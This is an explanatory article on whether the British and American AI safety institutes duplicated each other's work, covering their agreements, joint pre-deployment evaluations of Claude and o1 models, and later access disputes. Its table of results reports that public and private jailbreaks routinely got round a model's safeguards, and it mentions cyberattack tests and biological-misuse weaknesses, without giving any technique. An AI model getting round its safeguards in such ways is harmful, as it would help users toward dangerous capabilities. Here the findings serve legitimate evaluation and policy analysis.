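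Britain's institute, at least, did not suffer much from the competition. Two years later, *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, counted seven other national institutes, including the American one, and described the British institute as the only well-resourced one.

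## Did two institutes duplicate each other's work?

Only a few companies build frontier models, and most of them are American. With an institute in each country, two governments would ask the same companies for the same models, run similar tests and recruit from the same small group of specialists. The companies would lose time, and taxpayers in both countries might pay for much the same findings.

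### What people were worried about

In November 2023, Daniels and Manancourt reported that AI companies, which they did not name, were privately worried about the growing number of institutes that wanted to examine their technology. They also thought it unclear how the British and American institutes would collaborate, given that the vast majority of leading developers were in the US and the US government was nervous about national security.

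Věra Jourová of the European Commission said that the EU's planned "permanent research structure" would have to cooperate with the two institutes to prevent duplication, according to Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023). The EU's structure would be a third body, so she presumably thought duplication was manageable. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitisation, was less convinced by a network of national institutes and told Sifted she would prefer companies to pool their research and safety efforts in something more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Such a panel would still need someone else to test the models.

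Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director, said in a public interview in July 2024 that spending on AI safety was a fraction of spending on AI development, and that the new institutes should not be "duplicating functions" (transcript in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024).

Her interviewer, Gregory Allen of CSIS, was worried instead that if governments measured safety in different ways, American companies would need separate compliance departments and technical methods for each country. This is the opposite of duplication, where the tests are too alike. Shared methods would solve Allen's problem, but they would reduce duplication only if each institute also accepted the other's results instead of repeating the test.

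In a later review, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. Their summary for IAPS, a think tank, lists redundancy among analysts' criticisms. This meant overlap with existing institutions, such as the bodies that develop technical standards, rather than between one country's institute and another's. The review therefore supports the duplication argument less than the word "redundancy" suggests.

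### The case for a network

Britain was encouraging more institutes. On 1 November an official involved in the talks told Sifted that the British would spend the next day trying to persuade many other governments to set up their own. This is hard to reconcile with a plan for Britain to do everyone's testing, even if some officials had hoped for that earlier in the autumn.

Sunak also secured a testing agreement at the summit. Nine companies agreed to let government agencies in ten countries and the EU test their next models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. If all ten countries and the EU had used the agreement in full, each company would have faced eleven sets of testers, and the American institute would have been only one of them.

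A single hub would spare companies most of the repetition, but other governments would have to act on results they could not check. Evaluation results depend on choices such as how testers word the prompt, which tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow. A second team that makes those choices independently may catch a mistake or find an ability that the first team missed.

Secrecy is another obstacle to a hub. Some tests need classified knowledge, which governments share with few foreigners, so a hub that served dozens of countries would probably receive less of it than a national institute would.

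Governments also want different things from a test. CFG, a European think tank, noted that the EU's AI Office, unlike the national institutes, has to enforce the AI Act. An official who might penalise a company needs a different kind of evidence from one who advises ministers.

These are good reasons for a country to have some testers of its own, but not for every country to test every model. A small institute could do more good by checking a few important results than by repeating every test.

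### The agreement of April 2024

In April 2024 Raimondo and Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes, which took effect immediately. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, both sides would align their scientific approaches and share both technical research and information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. They intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges. They also committed to developing similar partnerships with other countries.

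Both sides made the same commitments. The announcement did not assign biology to one institute and cyberattacks to the other, or commit either to rely on the other's findings. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo said the aim was to stay "aligned and coordinated to the greatest extent possible" as the institutes developed tests and guidelines. The plan was more to avoid incompatible tests, which was Allen's concern, than to divide the work.

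The agreement still saved some effort because the two institutes could share tools. Britain's institute had built Inspect, a software library for running evaluations, and made it free for anyone to use. It argued that open-source software could help people coordinate across borders and institutions. Kelly told CSIS that her institute had been able to use much of the British work on evaluations, "so that we're not reinventing the wheel". She had good reason to welcome that work, since Allen put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year.

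### How the joint tests worked

Britain began testing unreleased models before the United States did. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark recalled in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the British institute examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. Both institutes then tested an upgraded version of Sonnet before its release on 22 October.

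The two institutes "ran separate but complementary tests" in four areas, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The table gives the main results. Comparison scores are for the best of the other models each institute tested.

| Area | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice research questions: well below human experts on most types, but above them on DNA and protein sequences when the model could use software tools | No published results |
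| Cyberattacks | 40 public challenges: solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model | 47 challenges, 32 of them private: solved 36% at "apprentice" level, against 29% |
| Software and AI development | Nine public machine learning tasks: average score of 57%, against 48% (100% is the best human result) | Software engineering: 66%, against 64%. General reasoning: 47%, against 35% |
| Safeguards | Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks worked routinely |

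The institutes overlapped much more in the subjects they tested than in the tasks they used. In the cyber tests, both asked the model to break into computer systems and find hidden strings of text, and gave it ten attempts at each challenge. But the US institute took all its challenges from Cybench, a public collection, while the UK institute used 15 from a separate competition and 32 that it had commissioned or written itself. The full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes a common design for the AI agents, and the US institute adapted two public sets of tasks to run on the UK's Inspect software. The institutes worked together on their methods and on interpreting the results, and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

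The extra British challenges helped check for inflated scores. A model may do better on public challenges because it saw them and their solutions during training, but it is much less likely to have seen private ones. The British institute found slightly lower scores on its private tasks, though it had too few tasks to be sure why. The American cyber test used only public tasks, so it could not make this comparison.

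The cyber scores also show how little either institute could have concluded alone, since neither result shows which model was the better hacker. The new model trailed by one challenge out of 40 on the American test (32.5% to 35%) and led by one task out of 14 on the British apprentice-level tasks (36% to 29%).

The best evidence of wasteful duplication is in the tests of safeguards. Both institutes tried publicly known jailbreaks, found that they usually worked, and noted that this matched earlier research on other models. The British institute also had private jailbreaks, but the second set of tests did not change the conclusion.

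The two cyber teams also left some of the same gaps. Neither tested whether the model could write malicious software or manipulate people into giving up access, and both listed these for future work. Their time with the model was limited, so they might have learned more if one team had tested these abilities while the other looked for software flaws. But some of these abilities are difficult to test automatically, and the British team thought that studies with human participants might suit them better.

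MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel. That description is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the work was redundant. The institutes published no figures for staff time or cost. Britain also withheld its biology results, so outsiders can't tell how much the two teams repeated each other's work in biology, one of the areas that mattered most to both governments.

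In December 2024 the institutes published a similar test of o1, a model from OpenAI, this time covering cyberattacks, biology and software. On the American cyber challenges, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model, and completed three cryptography challenges that no other model had. But on the British apprentice-level cyber tasks, it solved 36%, against 46% for the best comparison model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error, and that the version of o1 tested had trouble using tools.

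A government could have thought o1 was a clear advance in hacking if it saw only the American figures, or a step back if it saw only the British ones. This disagreement is the strongest evidence in the published results for having two teams with different tasks. Neither institute reran the other's test, so this was not strict replication, and the disagreement could come from the tasks, the agents or chance.

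The American team also had help from government specialists who would have been hard to send to a foreign hub. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Britain again published nothing on biology.

The institutes deliberately repeated the same test on one occasion. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. One benchmark covered 14 languages. NIST explained that the testers knew current models had probably mastered the other two, but that they wanted to learn how to run a test together more than they wanted to learn about Llama. They met weekly to coordinate.

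### From two institutes to a network

The testers were preparing for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the US hosted in San Francisco that November. The network's members were the US, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission, and the US was its first chair. TIME reported that the members chose three priorities: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems.

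Kelly had imagined a network in which countries built on each other's strengths, such as Canadian research on reducing risks and Singapore's work on detecting AI-generated content. In their founding statement, agreed in Seoul in May, the governments promised "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes. But as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* pointed out, the statement did not define specific goals or mechanisms for working together. Institutes were therefore free to specialise, but two could still choose the same speciality.

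The US became less involved after the change of administration in 2025. It did not take part in the network's second and third joint testing exercises, both of which Britain helped to lead, according to Opinio Juris. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US was still a member, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

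UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes how members later met in Seoul and produced a shared document on best practice. Britain had thus come to coordinate other countries' testers without doing their testing for them, which is close to what ministers meant by "hub" by the end of the Bletchley summit.

### New names and narrower mandates

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa argued in Opinio Juris that both now focused only on security risks, meaning threats from malicious actors, and had abandoned the wider range of harms that "safety" had covered. The British institute replaced references to "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references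 to unequal outcomes. NIST told scientists working with CAISI to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

Rachovitsa's "only" is too strong for Britain. In October 2026 the UK AISI website still described making AI "safe, secure and beneficial" as a task for governments, and it featured a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a subject broader than security. But both countries clearly moved toward security. In 2023 the American institute planned to work on discrimination and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. As the two governments put more weight on cyberattacks and biological weapons, their institutes had more reason to test for the same things.

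The two institutes still sometimes did different jobs for the same company. In 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in OpenAI's AI agents, while the British institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, according to LLMBase. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI reported within one business day. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. This is the clearest recorded division of labour between the two institutes, but it involves only one company and doesn't establish that they agreed to split the work.

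The British tools also stayed in use after the change of names. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, were using Inspect in November 2026. It counts similar organisations in ten other countries, often founded with British help. Britain has also continued to seek partners outside the US, and UK AISI published a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI in June 2026.

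### Who gets to test new models

By 2026 the two institutes had agreements with many of the same companies, as the duplication argument had predicted. In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to follow the Trump administration's policies, and described itself as the main contact between industry and the US government for testing. CEPA listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the companies that had recently agreed to share models with the British institute.

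In 2023, companies had feared a crowd of testers, but not all of those testers got access. CEPA reported that when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only non-American body allowed to assess it. Within a week, the institute published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Founding an institute evidently did not guarantee a country access to the most dangerous models, so the number of institutes is a poor measure of the burden on companies.

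The Mythos case doesn't show whether Britain and the US repeated each other's work. The US has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026 in addition to CAISI's evaluations, and outsiders cannot compare secret tests with British ones. The case does show that a second institute is useful to other governments, which without the British evaluation would have had to rely more heavily on Anthropic's own claims and whatever the Americans chose to tell them.

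CEPA's mid-2026 article quoted Herbie Bradley, who had helped set up the British institute, calling its partnership with the US government "very robust". That soon looked optimistic. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Ross Kelly of ITPro wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that a senior US official had told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly added that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

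The administration dropped the request in October, as the Telegraph first reported and The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days of interruption and noted that the institute still relied on the companies' goodwill.

The episode is a stronger argument against a single hub in London than against having two institutes. Washington could have asked American companies to withhold their models from such a hub, and every country that relied on it would then have lost its early tests at the same time. A hub in the US would have had better access, but other governments would have had to wait for American officials to share their findings. National institutes don't fully solve this problem either, because they can do little testing before release if companies don't give them the models.

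Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the British institute to depend less on early access. They suggested that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers, with Inspect as the common standard, and do more research on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This would reduce its overlap with CAISI on new models, but bring it closer to the standards and guidance work that the American institute began with.
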